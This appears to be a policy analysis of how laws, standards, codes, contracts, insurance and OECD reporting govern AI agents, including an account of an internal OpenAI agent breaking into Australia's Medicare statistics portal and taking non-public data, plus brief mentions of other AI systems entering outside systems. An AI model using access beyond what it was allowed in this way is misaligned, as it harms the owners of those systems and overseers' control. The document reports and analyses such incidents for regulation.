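California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's counterpart takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced the wording legislators had passed in 2025. Illinois also has a law that starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

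The California and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing its models' risks. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry consensus best practices".

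Guidance thus enters the law indirectly. Legislators largely let developers choose their own safeguards, but developers must keep to what they choose. Suppose a company's framework promises that a person will review every serious alert about an agent within an hour, but a review takes two days. The company has broken the law, while a rival that promised only "timely" review may not have. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Publishing the frameworks partly counters this, because customers and journalists can compare them.

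Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer also may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that names its contacts and main owners. It must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the supervising office's costs. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for any company the rule covers. Chip Dispatch reports larger fines of up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for later ones.

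South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates AI by what it is used for as well as by model size. Companies that offer AI for "high-impact" purposes, such as hiring or loan screening, must manage its risks, have people supervise it, explain its results as far as technically possible and keep documents showing what they did. A Korean bank with a loan agent therefore already has duties similar to those that EU law will impose almost two years later, in December 2027, but the Korean penalties for breaking them are much lighter.

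| | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 22 January 2026 |
| **Who has the main duties** | Large developers of frontier models | The same | Companies offering high-impact AI; developers of the largest models |
| **Main duty** | Publish a risk framework and follow it | The same, and file a disclosure statement | Risk management, human supervision, explanation, records |
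| **Incident reports** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Developers of the largest models need a system for handling incidents |
| **Highest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won (about $20,000), with none planned in the first year |

None of the three laws makes a company widen an agent's autonomy in stages. Their record-keeping requirements are stronger, although outsiders will see only some of the records. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (Public.Law, 2026), developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports go to the state, which need not release them under its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law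 Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

New York's ability to check any of this will depend on its staff. Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire at the state's AI oversight office only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The state's attorney general set up a separate enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A bill in the State Senate would add outside verification that developers follow their frameworks, though each developer would hire its own verifier.

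### From a UK code to a European standard

In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. It has 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. One is that organisations that run AI systems should log what the system and its users do, so that after an incident investigators can work out what happened. Another is that designs should allow human oversight.

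The government took the code to ETSI, which turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223, around the end of the year. An ETSI committee can approve a specification on its own, but a European Standard also needs the support of national standards bodies, which then adopt it as a national standard.

The text gained authority at each step. No company has to follow it merely because it is a European Standard, but others can now make it compulsory more easily. A buyer can write "the supplier shall comply with EN 304 223" into a contract, whereas a contract that referred to general government advice would leave both sides arguing about what it required. A legislator can cite the standard in the same way. The EU has given the job of writing standards for the AI Act to two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, so a company cannot assume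 that following the ETSI text satisfies the Act.

### Public bodies and their suppliers

Governments can bind their own departments without passing a law. Canada's guide for federal employees contains many of the controls in the Singapore framework, and it provides for an agent's permissions to grow as staff gain confidence in the agent. It also says that when the person accountable for an agent leaves, the department should pause the agent, switch it off or formally give it a new owner, which other codes largely do not cover.

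The Government of Canada calls the document guidance, although it uses the word "must" in places. The binding text is the separate Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and the guide tells employees to check whether the directive applies. Under the directive, a department must assess the impact of an automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions, and a person must make the final decision where the impact is high. The directive would not cover an agent that schedules meetings, but it would probably cover one that recommends who receives a benefit, even if the department describes the agent as an assistant.

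Australia's equivalent is an addendum on agents to the government's technical standard for AI. It adds eight statements with 25 criteria, on subjects such as memory, approvals, monitoring and the tools an agent may use. The Australian Government describes the addendum as "best-practice guidance". It also says agencies "must follow the requirements below", but then lists laws, policies and standards "to consider", so on this wording the addendum is advisory. A separate policy on the responsible use of AI binds most federal agencies, which must name accountable officials and publish statements about how they use AI.

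Neither document directly obliges a company to do anything, but an agency can turn the criteria into conditions of a tender. A company that wants to sell an agent to an Australian department may then have to provide the "transparent, auditable reasoning logs" that the addendum describes, and failing to do so would be a breach of contract.

### Financial supervision

Financial firms already have to supervise their business and keep records of it, so a regulator can apply those duties to AI agents without writing a new rule. FINRA, the body that oversees securities brokers in the United States, did this in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. It warns that agents may act without a person checking, exceed their authority, and take steps that are hard to trace. It suggests that brokers consider where a person should oversee an agent, how to track its actions and decisions, and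 how to restrict what it can do.

These suggestions create no new legal duty. But FINRA's Rule 3110 already requires every broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the law, whether a person or a program does the work. A broker whose AI agent places unsuitable orders would have to explain how it supervised the agent, and would have a weak defense if it had ignored FINRA's questions.

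In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for financial institutions, which cover AI agents. Breaching the authority's guidelines is not an offence, but it considers how well an institution follows them when it assesses that institution's risk. A bank such as OCBC therefore has more reason to document its agents' limits than a manufacturer with no supervisory authority.

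### Contracts and insurance

Most companies will encounter these duties through contract terms set by others. *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, FRB Law's briefing for New York businesses, predicts that most of them will not be regulated directly but may notice the Act when customers and suppliers examine their risk management.

IMDA advises organisations to set out each party's responsibilities in the contract and to consider, in particular, terms on security, performance and data protection. If the supplier will not agree to adequate terms, the buyer should reconsider whether it can accept the risk. IMDA leaves the wording to the parties. For the manufacturer's invoice agent, the terms might look like this.

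| Subject | Possible clause | What it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Supplier refunds the month's fee if a random sample of 299 payments contains three or more errors | An argument about whether the agent is "accurate" |
| Security | Each agent has its own identity and a key limited to its task | A thief using one stolen key everywhere |
| Data protection | Supplier may not train models on invoices, and deletes its copies after 90 days | Bank details remaining with the supplier for years |
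| Records | Supplier hands over logs of tool calls and access within five working days | An investigation that stops at the supplier's door |

The manufacturer should add a duty to give notice before changing the model, so that it has time to test the agent again.

Public buyers in the EU have published model clauses for buying AI. These were updated in March 2025 and include a version for high-risk systems with terms on logging, human oversight and audits. Contracts between private companies are rarely public, so it is hard to tell how many buyers obtain such terms. A medium-sized manufacturer may have to accept the supplier's standard contract, and software suppliers commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. Under such a limit, if the manufacturer pays €30,000 a year and the agent sends €100,000 to a fraudster, the supplier would owe at most €30,000, even if it were entirely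 at fault.

Insurers can also impose conditions, and some already affect an invoice agent. Policies against payment fraud often require the insured company to confirm a supplier's new bank details, for instance by phoning a number it already has. If an agent updates the details without confirming them, the insurer may refuse to pay. The manufacturer sends invoices with new bank details to staff, so it can meet the condition if they confirm the details.

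Insurers are also deciding whether to cover AI at all. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the US insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies from January 2026. Some insurers sell cover for AI. Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers a policy against losses when a system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. A claim under such a policy depends on evidence of how the system performed at the assessment and afterwards, so the buyer needs good records even if no law requires them.

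### Guidance as evidence of reasonable care

A person harmed by a company's AI agent can often sue the company for negligence. They have to prove that the company did not take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. Few statutes define reasonable care for a new technology, so both sides offer evidence of what careful companies do, and published guidance is an obvious source of that evidence.

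Suppose the manufacturer's agent sends a supplier's bank details to an impostor, and the supplier loses €50,000. The supplier could point out that government agencies warned in May 2026 about agents with broad access and recommended least privilege. The manufacturer could answer that the joint guidance is general and not binding, and that few businesses fully follow its first recommendation. The guidance would probably help the supplier most as proof that the danger was well known, which makes it hard for the manufacturer to claim that nobody could have foreseen the loss.

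Following common industry practice is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owner of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs did not carry radios at the time. A court could likewise find that a company should have stored an agent's logs where the agent could not access them, even if most of its competitors had not.

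The closest precedent for using official guidance against a company comes from data security. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, sued the hotel group Wyndham after hackers stole its customers' card details. Wyndham argued that it did not have fair notice of what the law required. In 2015 an appeals court rejected the argument, partly because the FTC had published a guidebook for businesses in 2007. The guidebook advised against many of the practices in the FTC's complaint, although it imposed no requirements.

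A company can also bind itself by claiming to follow a voluntary code. The FTC has brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely said they took part in voluntary schemes for transferring personal data from Europe. It could presumably bring a similar case against a company that advertises that it follows the Hiroshima Code or the joint guidance but does not. Vague wording would make such a case difficult, since it is hard to prove that a company failed to "devote attention" to a risk.

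Texas has gone further by writing the link into a statute. Under its AI law, in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. New York offers no such defence. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) shows that the duties in the RAISE Act add to other legal duties and do not limit anyone's existing rights, so a developer that follows the Act can still lose a negligence case.

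No court ruling or FTC order appears to have measured a company's agent against the 2026 codes yet, but a company can be held liable without them. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and, without relying on any AI code, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An FTC investigation may provide a more relevant test. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the agency confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The investigation does not establish that either company broke the law.

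Deployers are easier to sue than model developers, because the deployer usually has the contract with the customer and the developer can say it didn't know how the deployer set up the agent. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, concludes that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for developers. These gaps are a particular problem when a developer's own agent causes harm before any deployer is involved.

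### The breach of a Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister released to parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending and had already failed to get non-public data from one health agency.

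OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. OpenAI wrote that the agent had read program files and settings and created a small test file, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

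| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discovers and records the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

Australia had no rule on when an AI developer must report such an incident, to whom, or with what evidence. The joint guidance, which Australia's cyber security agency led, came out just over a month before the breach, but it was advice to organisations adopting agents and gave the government no authority over a foreign developer's research. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), finds the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticises the government, whose procedures for malicious cyberattacks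 were not designed for identifying an incident of this kind.

A 72-hour deadline running from 12 August would have brought the report forward by 26 days. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, and the deadline would not have reduced the nine days when the news stayed within the government.

The American laws would probably not have helped either, although California's was already in force and OpenAI is based there. Both California's law and New York's define a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm. In New York, catastrophic harm starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage. Both laws also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An agent that reads files on a statistics server seems to fall outside all of these categories. Any report would have gone to a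 US state, which would have had no obvious duty to pass it on to the Australian government.

PM&C makes a broader recommendation, that the government consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", even if no one is hurt. It also suggests ways to encourage reports of near misses. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) describes one option, protecting companies that disclose them. This matters because a company that fears prosecution may look less hard for its own incidents, and OpenAI found this one by searching its records.

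On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new regulator. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security throughout development and quickly notify the government of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). They would also have to assess risks and disclose their safety frameworks, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The government's AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

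The review also proposed a crime of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if a model it had developed caused harm and the company had not taken "reasonable steps" to stop this. Codes of practice would be among the first places prosecutors and defendants looked to decide which steps were reasonable, so a code that is not binding today could help decide a criminal case.

These are still plans. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule and no start date, and the government intends to introduce its bill in 2027. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* describes how OpenAI has apologised to parliament and promised new internal measures. The company will face no criminal penalty, according to a Guardian report cited by Bot Mutiny. Prime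 Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June breach would have violated the planned law.

### Whether the rules should be binding

Critics of voluntary codes argue that they let companies choose their own duties, and the Medicare case supports them, because OpenAI decided when to tell Australia, whom to write to and how much to include. In the International Bar Association's September 2026 report, *Artificial intelligence*, the lawyer Fiona Phillips sees an imbalance of power, since governments lack the companies' technical expertise and knowledge of what happens inside the models. The report also describes a UK parliamentary committee's call for a single statutory body to oversee AI. Laws like New York's, which are based on companies' own frameworks, only partly address this criticism, because each company still writes most of the rules it has to obey.

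Others fear that early laws would make immature practices permanent. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Research on human approval partly supports this argument. A legislature that had required a person to approve every action of an agent would have made companies spend heavily on a control that works poorly when requests are frequent. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, partly because the standards were not ready.

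Another objection is that regulation favours large companies. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.05% for one earning $10 billion. Revenue thresholds protect the smallest companies, but not a challenger that has just crossed the threshold. Large developers also have more staff to send to the committees that develop "industry consensus best practices".

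Both arguments arose in November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law requiring leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators. Governments could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit.

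Sacks's criticism fits some of these proposals better than others. Anthropic already hosts evaluators from METR. If the law required every leading developer to do the same, Anthropic's rivals would have to compete for the few qualified people left. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would first slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A power to block training could help or hurt any company, depending on who used it and whether a court could review the decision.

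Microsoft also wants binding rules, and its proposal sensibly separates compulsory reports of defined critical incidents from protected sharing of near misses and warning signs. A duty to report does not depend on knowing which safeguards work, so the worry about immature practice hardly applies to it, and reporting is little burden for a small company. The case for compulsory controls is weaker for now, except where the control is simple to check, such as giving each agent its own identity or keeping its logs where it cannot change them. Legislators who start with reporting will still have to define an incident more broadly than California and New York have, or companies may again be able to choose whether to disclose a breach like the one in June.

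## What organisations report doing

The G7 governments asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, to monitor the Hiroshima Code, and it opened a reporting framework in February 2025. Participating organisations answer a questionnaire about how they manage AI risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Since 2026 the questionnaire has included questions directly about agents, so the answers give some evidence of how far companies follow the codes' recommendations.

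### How the reporting framework works

The OECD launched the current version of its questionnaire, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, in May 2026. According to *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026), the questionnaire's seven themes cover the Code's eleven actions and include risk evaluation, security, incident management and ways of identifying AI-generated content. Several questions combine tick boxes with space for a description, so readers can count the organisations that report a practice and see how each one carries it out. Organisations also state their role, such as model developer, and can name the tools and metrics they use.

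Developers, deployers and providers of advanced AI may report, according to the OECD's page on the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. They must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or to the Global Partnership on AI, a related group of governments, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, points out that this shuts out companies in up to 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

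Under the rules in *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD's secretariat checks that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. It does not assess the substance of the answers it publishes. The organisation attests that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge. To stay on the OECD's public list, it must report again at least every 12 months. A place on the list is not an endorsement or a certificate of compliance with the Code.

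The OECD may remove an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. Since the secretariat does not check the answers, removal probably depends on a journalist, an employee or a regulator finding the problem first.

### From 25 reports to 31

The first round produced 25 reports in 2025. The OECD site's latest analysis draws on 31, which organisations submitted between June and September 2026. The increase is modest, given that the OECD had simplified the questionnaire to attract smaller companies. When version 2.0 launched, more than 50 organisations promised to complete a report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Paris's public transport operator and a preparatory school. Even if all 31 reports came from this group, at least 20 of its members were missing from the analysis. The OECD will include their reports in its next full study if they arrive by 15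 January 2027, a deadline it extended from 1 September 2026.

Bogen and colleagues examined the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States, and 18 of the 24 organisations had at least 250 employees. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had sat on the task force advising on the framework's design submitted a report.

The two rounds are hard to compare because their questions differed. Responses in the first round also varied in scope: 13 organisations described practices across the whole company, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. A percentage could therefore change between 2025 and 2026 because of the questionnaire or the participants, even if no company changed what it does.

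### What the reports contain about agents

*Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026), published on 1 December, counts 26 organisations that build or deploy agents. Their use ranges from a handful of internal research agents to agent features in thousands of product releases.

| Reported practice | Organisations | What the count cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Builds or deploys agents | 26 of 31 (84%) | How much access the agents have |
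| Has specific practices to identify agents' risks | 20 of 26 (77%) | Whether these practices find the serious risks |
| Describes how its risk management covers agents over a system's life | 16 of 26 (62%) | Whether staff reassess an agent after changing its model or tools |
| Assesses the whole system as well as the model | 8 of 26 (31%) | Whether any agent lost a permission as a result |

The eight organisations in the last row look at the agent's tools, data, memory, workflows and connections to other systems, which is roughly what IMDA and the World Economic Forum recommend. A small company can do this too. One with fewer than ten employees checks which connectors and tools each AI product can reach, and what the product could do "without human action".

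Six organisations build or deploy agents but report no specific practices for identifying the agents' risks. They may still address those risks through a general procedure for all software. An organisation can also report a practice that its staff rarely follow.

Because the participants volunteered, the 77% can't be generalised to all companies with a known margin of error. A company without controls has little reason to publish a report about them, so the shares among all companies that use agents are probably lower. This makes the 31% more informative than the 77%, because if fewer than a third of the volunteers describe an assessment of the whole system, the practice is unlikely to be common elsewhere. The main doubt is whether some organisations do such assessments but left them out of the form, which takes about three to four hours to complete, according to the OECD's pilot instructions.

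### Interviews with 25 organisations

In September, the OECD also published an interview study, *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026). According to *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), a detailed summary on a South Korean forum for AI programmers, the researchers contacted 74 organisations and interviewed the 25 that agreed in time. They chose candidates for their contribution to the technology and relevance to industry, and tried to include a range of regions, sizes and types.

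Nine of the 25 participants are Japanese and four are American. Germany and Canada have two each, seven other countries have one each, and the last is GSMA, an international association of mobile network operators. Two of the four authors work at an expert centre in Tokyo, which may partly explain the number of Japanese participants.

*Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) found that none of the 25 organisations reported deploying agents with unrestricted autonomy. For now, they use agents mainly where the task is structured, someone can validate the result, and errors are limited or reversible. Many have checkpoints, and the Korean summary says that a person usually approves irreversible actions, such as making payments or deleting data, before the agent takes them. In customer support, for example, an agent searches internal documents and drafts a reply,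 which an employee corrects and sends.

These practices are close to what the Singapore framework recommends, but the agreement is not fully independent evidence because IMDA, which wrote the framework, is one of the 25 organisations in the study. The finding on autonomy covers only 21 organisations that deploy agents, because Anthropic and Microsoft count only as developers in the study, Japan's communications ministry took part as a regulator, and GSMA is a trade body.

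An organisation can also deny giving an agent "unrestricted" autonomy if it imposes any limit at all. The manufacturer could let its invoice agent make every payment without approval, cap each one at €1 million, and truthfully say that the agent's autonomy was not unrestricted. The finding therefore rules out only the most extreme policy and does not show that these organisations practise graduated autonomy.

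Restrictions can also fail. The Anthropic model that got into outside organisations' systems did so in testing, not deployment, so the incident does not contradict the finding. But it is a reason not to assume that reported limits work.

The study describes its results as illustrative and acknowledges several limits. The researchers interviewed only organisations already researching or deploying agents, some of which were more open than others, and did not measure or independently check the reported benefits and controls. Within those limits, the interviews are useful evidence of what practitioners still struggle with. Interviewees named a shortage of tools for evaluating agents, prompt injection, and uncertainty about which company is responsible when several are involved. Google and Deutsche Telekom were among the participants, so smaller deployers probably face the same problems with fewer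 people to solve them.

### Evidence from outside the OECD

MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG's *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (2025) has a much larger sample, 2,102 respondents in 116 countries. According to BCG (2025), 35% of companies were already exploring agentic AI and another 44% planned to deploy it soon, but few had developed the management frameworks they needed for it. This is weak evidence about particular controls, because a company with no plan for redesigning its workflows may still require approval for every payment, and one with an impressive plan may have no usable logs. BCG is also a consultancy that can sell help with such frameworks. The survey took place in spring 2025, a year before the joint guidance and before most of the advice on agents existed.

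*The AI Agent Index* (2025) is a public database of deployed agents compiled by academic researchers. They set criteria for inclusion and documented each qualifying system's components, uses and risk management, so a developer could not stay out simply by declining to report, as it could with the OECD's voluntary reporting. The researchers found plenty of information about what the agents could do and much less about how developers managed the risks. However, they relied largely on published information, so they could not see controls that companies keep private. The index dates from February 2025, and the market has changed a great deal since.

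### What reporting achieves

Bogen and colleagues assessed the first round by reading the 24 reports, collecting 110 survey responses and interviewing people who had designed or used the framework. They found that completing the questionnaire can lead staff at participating organisations to clarify who is responsible for what, notice gaps and bring scattered policies together. Business customers could also use the reports to compare suppliers. However, about half of the survey respondents knew the framework only in outline, even though the researchers had recruited them through AI-related networks and mailing lists.

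The reports were weaker as evidence of what companies do. Most answers were general and hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from plans and pilots, and they described safety tests but rarely gave results such as error rates. Part of the problem was that questions of the form "Does your organization do X?" invite little more than a yes. But some of the best-known model developers could have given more detail and instead linked to policies on their own websites. A company can edit those pages later, which leaves readers unsure what it originally reported.

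The study has ties to the companies it assesses. Google, Microsoft and Amazon give Brookings unrestricted donations, and one of the authors, Joshua Meltzer, has since moved to Amazon's cloud business. Bogen and colleagues list Amazon among the first-round participants. Their criticism of large developers suggests that these ties did not soften the assessment much.

They recommended a mix of structured and open questions, which version 2.0 now has. The structured questions make answers easier to compare, but a ticked box shows little about how well a control works. For example, the manufacturer could truthfully report that a person approves its large payments whether its reviewers catch 80% of planted errors or 20%.

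Two of their other proposals would address this more directly. One is to add quantitative measures, and the other is for organisations to disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, when, and with what findings. The second seems more valuable, because readers cannot check an error rate that a company calculates for itself.

Companies may resist changes that make weak practices visible. University of Tokyo researchers who interviewed 11 first-round participants heard objections to a proposed system for scoring the reports. Bogen and colleagues suggest that, as an incentive, governments and large customers could favour suppliers with good reports when awarding contracts. Without independent checks, however, this would also reward suppliers for exaggerating.

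### Whether the controls reduce incidents

A stronger test of the codes would compare how often agents cause harm in organisations with and without these controls. The OECD's interviews contain no measurements and the first-round reports contain few, so neither allows this comparison.

Public incident records are too incomplete to fill the gap. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents or that independent investigators examine them. The public has learned of recent cases from researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies whose systems AI agents entered. California officials said that even the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

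Raw incident counts would not be comparable even if every company reported honestly, because a company with good logs finds incidents that a company with worse logs misses. The table compares two hypothetical companies with the same number of agents doing the same work.

| | Company with good logs | Company with poor logs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful incidents | 10 | 20 |
| Share it detects | 80% | 20% |
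| Incidents it reports | 8 | 4 |

The second company appears twice as safe, although its agents cause twice as many incidents. The two companies would probably also use their agents differently. A company that trusts its controls may give its agents riskier work, while a cautious one may combine strong controls with easy tasks. Researchers would have to account for these differences in use before attributing any difference in safety to the controls.

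An experiment inside one organisation would avoid most of these problems. The manufacturer could randomly assign its 2,000 discrepant or unusually large invoices to one of two approval procedures and plant errors of equal difficulty in both groups. If it planted 20 errors a month, they would make up about 1% of the invoices, and after ten months each procedure would have been tested on 100 errors. If one procedure caught 80% of them and the other 60%, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 8 to 32 percentage points.
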